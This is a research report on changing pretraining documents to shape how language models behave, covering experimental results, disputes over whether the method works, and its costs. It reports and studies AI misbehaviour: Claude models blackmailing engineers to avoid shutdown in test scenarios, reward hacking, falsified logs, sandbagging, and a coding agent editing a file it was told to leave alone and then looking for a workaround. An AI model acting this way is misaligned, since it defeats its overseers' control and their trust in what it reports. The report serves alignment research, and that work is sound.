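# Pretraining-data alignment interventions: their cost, their adoption, and their priority for making automated AI researchers trustworthy

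## What are pretraining-data alignment interventions?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text in an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. They then train it on conversations and tasks until it works as a chat assistant or as an agent that uses software tools. Alignment is the effort to make the model behave as its developers and users intend, and most alignment research has focused on the later training. A pretraining-data alignment intervention (a data intervention, for short) changes the pretraining documents, so that the model learns from a different account of how AI systems behave before developers train it to act as one.

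Models learn about the world from text that includes many portrayals of AI systems, often as villains. If a model's expectations about AIs come partly from these portrayals, a developer might improve the model by improving the text it is trained on.

### The training stages

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. A training algorithm shows the model text, compares the model's guess at the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct guess more likely. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters this way on 500 billion tokens of web text. Commercial models are far larger but are pretrained in broadly the same way.

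Midtraining continues the same training on a smaller amount of higher-quality text. Tice and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for this stage, and also increased the length of text their models could handle at once from 2,048 tokens to 16,384. The result is a base model, which can continue any document but hasn't yet been trained to answer questions. Given a question, it may answer or continue with a list of further questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

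Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample conversations. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million of them. Preference training then teaches the model to favor the better answer in each pair it is shown. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm strengthens the behavior that scored well. Tice and colleagues used the first two stages but not reinforcement learning, which frontier developers use heavily.

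Developers can apply a data intervention at any point before chat-style training starts. Tice and colleagues tried adding documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, during midtraining only, and in a short extra run of 1 billion tokens on the finished base model. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied the later kind of intervention, which they call alignment midtraining. It means further training a pretrained model on documents with alignment-relevant content, generally before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These documents look like articles, stories or reports, with no user and assistant turns. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) for training a base model on documents written by language models. In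 practice the two terms describe much the same operation.

### Filtering, upsampling and constitution documents

Filtering means removing documents of a chosen sort. Tice and colleagues used a two-stage blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters. It would remove, for example, a plot summary of *2001: A Space Odyssey* that dwells on HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills its crew. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, probably including much that has nothing to do with misbehaving AI. The researchers replaced the removed text by repeating documents they had kept, so that the filtered model trained on as much text as the others.

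Upsampling adds documents about a subject so that it makes up a larger share of the training data. For each of 2,671 test questions, Tice and colleagues had language models write thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts, film plots and science fiction, and made up about 1% of the training tokens. One question, which the model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from a passage of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, asks an AI to design its own successor. The AI can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. A document for this question might be a lecture about an AI that saw how it could pass on its own values, explained why it would not, and built what the developers had specified.

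Kutasov and colleagues prompted a pretrained model to write stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, but did not aim the stories at blackmail or the other dilemmas on which they tested Claude. This matters because a model that has seen documents about the test questions may just have learned the answers. Tice and colleagues, who wrote documents about some of their test questions, guarded against this by writing none for another 1,503.

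Constitution documents describe a particular model. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's written account of the values and character it wants Claude to have, and Kutasov and colleagues generated documents that convey it in different ways. Some state what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, while others report what Claude tends or prefers to do. For example, a document might be a magazine profile that reports that Claude admits its mistakes to users and explains why.

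Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on conversations, which they made by turning the same documents into questions and answers. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it, though the gap narrowed on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that pretraining has accustomed the model to learning facts from documents, whereas chat transcripts might teach it that the assistant is a character who makes things up about itself.

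A key risk, according to Kutasov and colleagues, is that the model may memorise the constitution without internalising it. Baines and colleagues saw something similar when they midtrained a model on the charter of a fictional shipping trade and then applied reinforcement learning. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning, then made the profitable choice anyway.

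### How reading could turn into conduct

Under the proposed mechanism, a model learns statements about AIs during pretraining much as it learns statements about any other subject. It can later apply these statements even when they don't appear in the prompt, which researchers call out-of-context learning. When a prompt identifies the model as an AI assistant, the model predicts text that would be plausible for an AI assistant, given what it learned about them. Post-training changes how the model behaves as an assistant, but only in the situations that developers thought to include. In other situations, the model falls back on the expectations it formed in pretraining.

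Tice and colleagues call these expectations the alignment prior, meaning the range of good and bad things a base model might do when a prompt gives it a particular role (a persona), and how likely each one is. This can be written as P(behaviour | persona, situation) before post-training. They estimate it crudely by giving the model two-option questions, like the one about the successor, and counting how often it prefers the misaligned option. Their ordinary base model preferred that option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added documents about well-behaved AIs.

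The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that the prior is bad because people have written so much about bad AIs, so the writing helps bring about what it describes. Upsampling good examples is an attempt to use the same process to improve the prior.

The best evidence for the fallback step from a production model concerns Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether their safety or capabilities training had accidentally encouraged this, but concluded that it was largely due to a gap in the safety data, which was nearly all ordinary chat, whereas the scenarios involved an agent with tools. When they changed the AI's name in one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more under names other than Claude, as one would expect if it had drifted out of its trained character and into a story.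 But the rate remained high under the name Claude too, and the name test can't show which texts the fallback behaviour came from. The researchers' suggestion that it came from science fiction is a reasonable guess.

Other Anthropic researchers found a similar split between chat and tool use in a model that had become broadly misaligned. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that standard alignment training made the model safe on chat-like prompts but left it misaligned on agentic tasks.

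Gaps can also arise when training data are plentiful but fit more than one motive. Baines and colleagues isolated this case in a toy world where a model dispatches trading ships and might choose among them by following a charter or by maximising profit. They midtrained one copy of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which the two motives lead to the same choice. In later cases where the motives led to different choices, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time. So the documents determined which motive the model followed when the examples fit both, but had little influence otherwise. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter-trained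 copy followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, doubts that the prior matters much. Critics had accused the group of feeding future models bad ideas. Its essay *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining is a minority influence on a model's alignment. The group points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained and hardly at all like the Terminator, and that it even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most internet text does not reflect.

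In an Anthropic experiment, documents claiming that Claude games its tests made Claude more likely to game them. The experimenters fine-tuned Claude on the documents, which made them far more salient than a few pages in a pretraining corpus would be. Post-training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of the effect.

Some of this argument is weak. Claude's pleasant behavior in chat, where it had a lot of safety training, is little evidence of what happens where it had less. Tice and colleagues have since put their documents into pretraining itself, although adding bad examples changed their models' behavior much less than adding good ones, roughly as AI Futures Project would have predicted.

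Their other argument seems stronger where it concerns agents. Developers now train models at length on coding and other problems with checkable answers, and the AI Futures Project expects this to give models a drive to succeed that leads them to treat instructions as obstacles. It cites a coding agent at the company Replit that edited a file it had been told to leave alone and, when blocked, looked for a workaround. If that is right, an agent in an unfamiliar situation may fall back on habits from reinforcement learning, and its pretraining data will matter less with each generation. The group admits that it has no formal argument linking a training stage's share of computing power to how much it shapes a model's values, and nobody else has one either.

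### Where the idea came from

Building preferences into pretraining predates the worry about stories in the training data. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters, small even for the time, to avoid offensive language, leaked personal details and badly styled code. Their most successful method, conditional training, kept the bad text and labelled it. Ordinary pretraining maximises log π(x), the log-probability that the model π gives to a document x. Conditional training splits the document into segments and maximises log π(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ), where each cᵢ is a marker meaning "good" if an automatic scorer rates the segment xᵢ above a threshold and "bad" otherwise. When the model is used, its input starts with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the method beat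 the usual practice of pretraining first and correcting the model afterwards.

Unlike the earlier work, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) focused on training data about AI. Published in March 2025, it popularized the hypothesis that text about misaligned AI might make models misaligned. Alexander Turner, the DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, discussed remedies that include giving more weight to positive material about AI and using conditional pretraining similar to Korbak's. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he calls the hypothesis still "pretty hypothetical".

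A month after Turner's essay, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied the older line of work to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They filtered out harmful web pages, tagged others, turned some into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and rewrote many to add context while keeping the information. One page offering a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows. Attacks meant to draw harmful output from the model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. This work still targeted harmful content in general, and Turner's hypothesis did not get a controlled test until Tice and colleagues varied only the text about AI.

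### Shaping conduct and removing knowledge

Developers also edit pretraining data for a different purpose, which is to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, out of a model. Tice and colleagues mention earlier work in which rigorous filtering left models with very little knowledge of the chosen topics. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Anthropic described a related approach that confines dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses) to modules that a developer can switch off.

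Such a measure succeeds if the model cannot answer, whereas a data intervention in the sense used here succeeds if the model could deceive its developers but does not. These aims can conflict. Many of Tice and colleagues' good examples show an AI considering the misaligned action before rejecting it, and the researchers suspect that their filtered model did worse than the upsampled one because its training data contained hardly any such choices. They do support removing some knowledge about AI safety, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching. But ignorance of deception would seriously handicap a system whose job is to study it in other models.

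This report compares methods because developers are handing more of their research to AI systems, including alignment research, and need grounds for trusting the work. Data interventions may provide some of those grounds at little extra cost, since the developer only adds documents to a training run that will happen anyway. But few organisations train frontier base models, so few can use the method where it would matter. Data interventions also compete for staff and computing power with three other approaches: character training, which teaches the finished assistant a stable set of values; honesty training, which rewards it for reporting truthfully what it did and knows; and interpretability audits, in which investigators look inside a trained model for hidden goals. The question is how much additional effort data interventions deserve, and from whom, if the aim is an automated researcher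 whose results people can rely on.

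## Do data interventions change how a model behaves, and does the change last?

Several groups have added documents about well-behaved AIs to a model's training and found that it then behaved better on at least some tests. They disagree about how far the improvement extends to situations unlike those in the documents and how much of it survives later training. The best-controlled evidence comes from small models, because few organisations can afford to pretrain a large one several times to vary what it learns about AI.

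### A controlled test on small models

Tice and colleagues compared four versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first trained on unfiltered text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The third trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and chose badly. The fourth also trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about such choices, but the AIs in them chose well.

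Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions, which cover subjects such as deception, power-seeking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The questions that have matching synthetic documents are based on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the rest are based on a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, and the misaligned action always has some practical advantage, such as letting the AI avoid shutdown. Small models often pick whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in eight versions, using four wordings and both orders of the options.

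The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For the figures after post-training, the prompt told the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Articles, base model | Textbook, base model | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
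| Unfiltered, plus bad examples | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The model trained with good examples did even better on the textbook questions than on the article ones, so it had not just memorised answers. However, the same author wrote both sets of questions in the same format about the same worries, and a textbook question about deception is fairly close to a document about deception.

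The bad examples raised the misalignment rate from 45% to 51% on the article questions and left it at 40% on the textbook ones. After post-training, however, the model that had seen them had a lower rate than the unfiltered model, 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. But when they added the bad examples late, during midtraining or just after it, the models remained worse than the unfiltered one, at about 42%. The evidence that bad portrayals make models worse is therefore much weaker than the evidence that good portrayals make them better.

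Post-training shrank the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with good examples by about a third, nearly all of it because the unfiltered model improved. The model with good examples didn't improve, and without a system prompt it got slightly worse, going from 9% to 13%. The researchers attribute this to the safety conversations in post-training, which deal mostly with toxic or dangerous requests from users and hardly touch on deception or power-seeking by the AI. Because the post-training was aimed at different behavior, the result is weaker evidence about how documents compare with post-training.

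Tice and colleagues also gave their questions to three publicly available models of about the same size, none of which had seen the synthetic documents. With the same prompt, Llama 2 chose the misaligned action on 19% of the article questions and OLMo 3 on 13%. OLMo 2 chose it on 8%, slightly less often than the model with good examples. The two OLMo models are much more capable, scoring 79% and 86% on a test of school mathematics on which none of the study's own models reached 40%. These results suggest that ordinary training, done well, can reach a similar score, and that the large gap in the study partly reflects a poor starting point. They don't undermine the causal claim, which rests on comparing models that had nearly everything else in common.

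The effect depended heavily on the kind of document. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewrote public-domain fiction to include friendly AIs, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a happy and steadfast AI companion. They also tried 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity whose name was a made-up symbol. Both sets worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes dilemmas. Perhaps the stories spent too many words on plot and scenery, or perhaps a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't generalize from a friendly AI in a story to a dilemma about oversight. The researchers also acknowledge that the dilemma documents may have worked better mainly because they resembled the test. Those documents barely changed the models' Big Five personality scores, which also suggests a fairly narrow effect.

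The study has other limits that matter for automated researchers. Its models are too weak to use tools or work through long tasks, so all it measures is which of two described actions they prefer. It involved no reinforcement learning, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each condition, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. When Tice and colleagues presented the work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether fine-tuning an ordinary model on the same documents would do as well, and they agreed that this was worth testing. (Their own runs with documents added late suggest that it might come close.)

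### A reasoning model with no safety training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a model much closer to a commercial one. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good examples (about 340 million tokens), trained a second on the same number of bad examples, and gave a third neither set. They then put all three through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable answers. They left out safety training because it might have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents. The three copies scored about the same on science and programming benchmarks.

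On the questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the copy given good examples scored best and the copy given bad examples scored worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies, including the one given no documents, scored much better than the small models had. This left less room for improvement, as the OLMo results would suggest.

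The order did not hold in more realistic conversations. OpenAI ran seven chat evaluations, including tests of compliance with the company's published rules for its models and of deception in real ChatGPT conversations of a kind that tends to provoke deception. On five, the copy with good examples and the copy with bad examples scored about the same. On one, a benchmark of concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs, the copy with bad examples did better. Both copies matched or beat the copy without documents on all seven.

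The interventions had no consistent effect when the models acted as agents. One set of tests, from the evaluation group Apollo Research, measures covert rule-breaking such as falsifying logs. Another consists of impossible coding tasks, such as writing a solution that runs faster than is possible, which a model can pass only by cheating. The copy with good examples was the best of the three at avoiding log falsification and collusion with other agents, but the worst at a task that involved verifying a long document. The three copies did not differ significantly when averaged over all the agentic tests.

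Bad examples didn't make OpenAI's model worse, as they should have if models simply imitated the AIs they read about. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both good and bad examples make alignment failures more salient to the model, which then learns good behaviour more readily during reinforcement learning. This would fit the result in the small models, where bad examples throughout pretraining led to better behaviour after post-training. It doesn't explain why bad examples did lasting harm when Tice and colleagues added them late, which is also when OpenAI added them. OpenAI also raises the possibility, which it didn't measure, that documents about AIs facing honesty tests may make a model better at recognising such tests. The model might then score well without being any more trustworthy.

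OpenAI's negative result is also narrower than it may look. The researchers tested one kind of document, in one quantity, at one point in training, on a model that never got the usual training in how an assistant should behave. They call their results preliminary and say they remain hopeful about other versions of the method.

### Stories and documents about Claude

Anthropic's researchers set out to stop Claude from resorting to blackmail in a test scenario. Claude acts as an agent with access to a company's email, and learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in up to 96% of runs, depending on the version of the test. Related scenarios tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

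Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the base models behind them. In a typical experiment, they trained a base model on synthetic documents and then on a small, general set of chat transcripts. They compared the result with a copy of the base model trained only on the transcripts. Both base models were made before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have learned about it in pretraining.

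Just 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution produced a significant drop in misbehaviour. A larger set, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another mixture of more than 300 million tokens cut it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. (The smaller sets were not random samples of the larger ones, so the trend partly reflects differences in content.)

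Some of the stories were about an AI with good mental health that could set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of them describe only a difficult exchange with a user. The researchers think the psychological content matters, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have had the same effect.

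They also checked whether the models were only reciting the constitution. Models that remembered more of it also answered open-ended questions about it better and blackmailed less, which suggests that they had absorbed some of the content. But the answers differed between "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The model had learned what Claude believes but did not fully identify as Claude, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

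To test whether the effect lasts, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning. Three had already been trained on constitution documents and then on different sets of chat data, while the fourth had been trained only on the general chat data. In a shorter account of the work, they write that the more aligned versions "maintained that lead over the run", both in avoiding bad behaviour and in showing actively admirable behaviour.

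This is a fairly easy test of persistence, though, because the reinforcement learning used environments that reward harmlessness, which pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. It shows that the effects of the two kinds of training add up, but not that the documents' effect would survive months of reward for getting code to pass its tests. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

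Anthropic's production models have also been through that sort of training, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. This is weak evidence that the documents work, because Anthropic changed other things in the same period, including its reinforcement learning environments and chat data, and trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios resembling the test. A perfect score is also not very strong evidence of alignment. After that direct training, Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did.

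### Why the results differ

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than their headline results suggest. Their most similar tests are of blackmail, which is one of the few behaviors where OpenAI's good examples worked as intended. The copy of the model trained on good examples behaved better than the copy trained on bad ones, and substantially better than the copy trained on neither. OpenAI found no effect on covert rule-breaking or on cheating at impossible coding problems, and Anthropic has not reported success with documents on those behaviors either.

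That offers limited reassurance about automated researchers. They will rarely have a chance to exploit an engineer's affair, but they will constantly have chances to game a metric or tidy up a log. Anthropic's tests do include research sabotage, which is relevant to the job. But that scenario poses an overt dilemma about whether to wreck someone else's work, which differs from the temptation to cut corners on one's own.

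Differences in the documents probably explain part of what remains. OpenAI's documents described assorted fictional AIs, while many of Anthropic's described Claude by name and gave reasons for its conduct, and Anthropic then trained the model to be Claude. A model may be more likely to apply a description to itself if the description uses its name. Differences in the writing might also explain why Anthropic's fiction worked when the stories of Tice and colleagues failed, since the Anthropic stories narrate how the AI reaches its decisions, whereas an AI companion in *Huckleberry Finn* is a minor character. Model size may matter just as much, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the documents.

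OpenAI's results don't show whether it matters what the documents say about alignment or only that they discuss it. Neither does Anthropic's main comparison, which was between models trained with the documents and models trained without them. But in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and found that they could adopt different values. Similarly, in the toy shipping world of Baines and colleagues, documents about following a charter and documents about maximising profit led to opposite choices. So content can matter a great deal, at least when the later training is supervised and leaves the choice open.

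The training that follows the documents matters too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about 10% of their pretraining documents, in which an assistant reflects in the first person on the preceding text in light of a constitution. Later chat training had to connect this character to the assistant that users would meet, a step the researchers call persona binding. When the chat data didn't match the character, the benefits shrank. OpenAI's model had no chat training of this kind, and its documents were about many different AIs, so its assistant may have had no clear character to bind to.

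The type of reinforcement learning could matter even more. Baines and colleagues compared training methods on cases where the charter and profit favored the same choice. With supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents made the model more likely to follow the charter when the two later conflicted, an uplift of 34%. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the uplift was 8%, and the model preferred profit whether or not it had seen the documents. This may be because picking the cheapest crew is an easier rule to find by trial and error. When the model could reason in writing first, the documents gave a moderate uplift that shrank slightly over 256 steps of training.

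This is a toy setting, and the researchers had to add the effects of midtraining to a model that had already been through its developer's post-training. But this single experiment reproduces the contrast between Anthropic's result and OpenAI's, using the same documents throughout. Documents seem to have the most effect when later training copies good examples or rewards good conduct, and the least when it rewards results without specifying how the model should reach them.

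### What later training can undo

Some further training seems to leave the advantage from the good examples intact. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 1.9 million conversations about programming and multiple-choice questions, none of them about alignment. Developers routinely do this kind of training to improve a model's skills, and earlier work had found that it can erode safety training. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, each model kept roughly the misalignment rate it had at the end of post-training.

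The model with good examples started out better aligned, but this did not consistently protect it from emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave generally. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their models on harmful medical advice, on reckless financial advice and on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned in every case. After the financial advice, the model with good examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

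In an AI that does research, this problem is more likely to come from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model that learns to do this on coding problems may come to see itself as the kind of AI that cheats. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that other Anthropic researchers addressed this by training models on documents that break the link between reward hacking and bad character. A model trained on these documents could learn to hack without becoming broadly misaligned.

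*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the opposite. The study used about 56,000 generated documents, or 200 million tokens, which present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their training environments. Training Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary text did not protect it. But the experiment started from Meta's chat-trained version of Llama, whose idea of itself may have been harder to change by then, and trained only a small set of added parameters. The result therefore doesn't rule out that such documents work earlier in training, though it would still be rash to count on the Anthropic result.

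A small amount of contrary data can reverse a preference learned in midtraining. In Baines and colleagues' shipping world, 164 profit-favouring examples reversed the model's preference. They totalled fewer than 100,000 tokens, compared with 190 million tokens of midtraining on the charter. The reversed model also abandoned the charter more readily as following it became more expensive, while a model that had seen no contrary examples followed it at every price the researchers tried.

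A developer who asked the model about its values would also have missed the reversal. In ordinary conversation, the model trained with the 164 contrary examples showed as much knowledge of the charter as an otherwise identical model trained without them, and endorsed it about as often. Its answers favored following rules over making a profit, but it chose profit when assigning ships. In real training data, cutting corners surely brings an advantage in more than 2% of examples, but a production run also includes data that push the opposite way, which the toy world lacks.

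### Larger models and more documents

The weak results so far might matter less if the effect grew with scale. Minder and colleagues offer the best evidence that the effect might grow. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion, and tested both on moral dilemmas that they had not targeted in training. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug rests on fabricated results and must decide whether to report them or hide them so that patients can keep the drug.

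Models that saw the assistant's reflections from the start of pretraining chose the risky action less often than models that saw them only near the end. The difference was about 4 percentage points at the smaller scale and 19 at the larger. At the larger scale, late exposure brought no improvement on these dilemmas, but it did make the models more resistant to users who tried to talk them into harmful answers. Early exposure also led models to put truthfulness and justice ahead of learning and creativity, which the other models preferred.

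Two models are weak evidence of a trend, especially since the larger one had both more parameters and more data. Both are tiny by commercial standards, and neither went through reinforcement learning. The result also fits poorly with Anthropic's, since Kutasov and colleagues added documents only after pretraining and still got large improvements. It may be that a small model needs exposure to an idea throughout training to learn it, while a large one can learn it late.

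Baines and colleagues tested larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters, and up to a billion tokens of midtraining. The documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model, regardless of how many were used. They affected models with 12 billion parameters or more, but contrary examples weakened the effect at every size, and changing the mix of fine-tuning examples mattered more than even a large increase in the number of documents.

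The researchers also measured how well documents teach rules that the fine-tuning examples don't cover. They demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules during fine-tuning, while the other two appeared only in the documents. A 27-billion-parameter model followed those two rules 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without them. For a 110-billion-parameter model, the documents raised the figure from 19% to 53%. The larger model benefited more, but it still broke the two rules almost half the time. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed the rules in action with general descriptions. The documents helped least in situations that developers can't demonstrate, which is where developers would most like to use them.

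### Is pretraining a minority influence?

In an essay written before all of these experiments, the AI Futures Project called pretraining a minority influence and forecast that its influence would shrink further. The group cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch that training for reasoning would grow from 1–10% of computing power to about half by 2026. If the argument is right, documents about AI should have little effect on a finished model, and less on each new one.

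Anthropic's results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of this claim. Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of Anthropic's post-training on a small Claude model, focusing on alignment data, and found that misbehaviour in the agentic scenarios fell only slightly before levelling off. Training on documents that never mentioned those scenarios cut the rate to less than a third. An influence that is minor in general can still determine how a model behaves in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

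Yet better post-training could close the same gap. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to their harmlessness environments, the model improved faster on the agentic tests, although it never needed the tools. Three million tokens of chat about other people's ethical dilemmas did at least as well as the documents. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, chat fine-tuning robustly instilled the desired traits in Google's Gemini 3 Flash. So part of pretraining's apparent influence on Claude 4 came from missing post-training data, which developers can make up for in more than one way.

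OpenAI's test supports the AI Futures Project more directly. On both chat and agentic evaluations, additional reinforcement learning changed the model's scores more than the choice of documents did. But the AI Futures Project expects training on checkable problems to make models treat rules as obstacles, and the scores mostly improved. As that kind of training went on, OpenAI's model got better on every chat evaluation except blackmail, though the agentic results were mixed. The model was small by today's standards, and the prediction is about much longer training, so it may still come true.

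However, the effect of late training seems to depend on how directly it bears on the choice at hand, rather than on how much computing power it uses. In the shipping world, a few contrary examples outweighed a whole corpus of documents. In another case, only 14 million tokens of stories noticeably changed a base model that had already finished pretraining. The experiment that the AI Futures Project itself relies on shows something similar. Training that addressed Claude's behaviour undid most of the effect of the documents about gaming tests, but reinforcement learning that taught it only how to format its answers left some of the effect in place.

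The group added that it would be good news if bad stories could make an AI bad, because developers could then supply a million good ones. Tice and colleagues supplied about 7.5 million, which made a large difference to how a model answered questions about what it would do. Nobody has yet shown that such stories make any difference to an agent that has spent most of its later training learning to get results.

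## What do data interventions cost?

A developer who uses a data intervention has to pay for the computing power for extra training and for generating the documents. Both are cheap, and a developer who adds the documents late in training could pay for them with a few thousand dollars. The intervention may also make the model less capable, and it takes up researchers' time and delays other work until they know whether it helped. These burdens are harder to price and are probably much larger.

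### Training on the added text

Developers measure training in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU-hours for each full run of 550 billion tokens, on processors of the same generation as Nvidia's H100. They assume a rental price of $1.75 an hour, which comes to $35,000 per model. (A supercomputing centre in Bristol gave them access to its machines, so this is not what they actually paid.)

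At that rate, the 500 million tokens of documents they added during midtraining took about 18 GPU-hours, worth $32. When they added documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, the 5.5 billion extra tokens took about 200 GPU-hours, worth $350.

For larger models, a standard approximation is that training takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations, where D is the number of tokens and N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time.) OpenAI trained its o4-mini-sized model on 340 million tokens of these documents. It has not published the model's size, but if 50 billion parameters are active, the extra training takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3.4 × 10⁸), or about 10²⁰ operations. An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 40% of that is a reasonable guess for a training run. Training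 on the documents would therefore take about 70 GPU-hours, which cost about $125.

If the documents have to make up a fixed share of the training, the compute they need grows with the size of the run. If a frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, one percent of that is 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3.5 million GPU-hours.

| Added training | H100-hours | Cost at $1.75 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million tokens, 6.9 billion parameters | 18 | $32 |
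| 5.5 billion tokens, 6.9 billion parameters | 200 | $350 |
| 340 million tokens, 50 billion active parameters | 70 | $125 |
| 1% of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 3.5 million | $6 million |

The estimates in the two lower rows are rough. Tice and colleagues trained at about 45% of the theoretical maximum speed. At that speed, the formula gives 14,000 hours, but the run took 20,000. That total includes post-training and probably some overhead that the formula leaves out. Frontier developers also use newer processors and pay different prices. But an error of a factor of two or three would matter little, because the gap between $125 and $6 million comes almost entirely from how many documents a large model needs.

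Nobody knows how many documents are needed. Tice and colleagues made their documents about 1% of the training tokens, and they list as an open question whether a fixed quantity would be enough for larger models. Anthropic's results are encouraging: a few hundred million tokens, and in one case only 14 million, changed the behaviour of models far larger than those Tice and colleagues used. Tice and colleagues also found that their models usually reached their final misalignment rate fairly early in midtraining, so they may have used more documents than they needed. Even $6 million would be only 1% of the cost of the run.

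A developer can also avoid using extra computing power by replacing ordinary text with the documents, but the model then loses whatever it would have learned from the replaced text.

### Writing the documents

Tice and colleagues paid about $500 per billion tokens for synthetic documents generated with two inexpensive models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at the discount providers offer for jobs that can wait. At that price, their full collection of nearly 15 million documents and about 11 billion tokens would cost about $5,500, but they generated some of it with open models and don't report the cost of running them. About half of the collection consists of bad examples for the experiment, so a developer who wanted only the good ones would pay about $2,750.

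For a small model, writing a document costs more than training on it. Under the assumptions above, writing a billion tokens costs $500, while training on them costs about $50 for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about $370 for one with 50 billion active parameters. Training becomes the larger expense above about 68 billion active parameters, unless the developer pays more for better documents.

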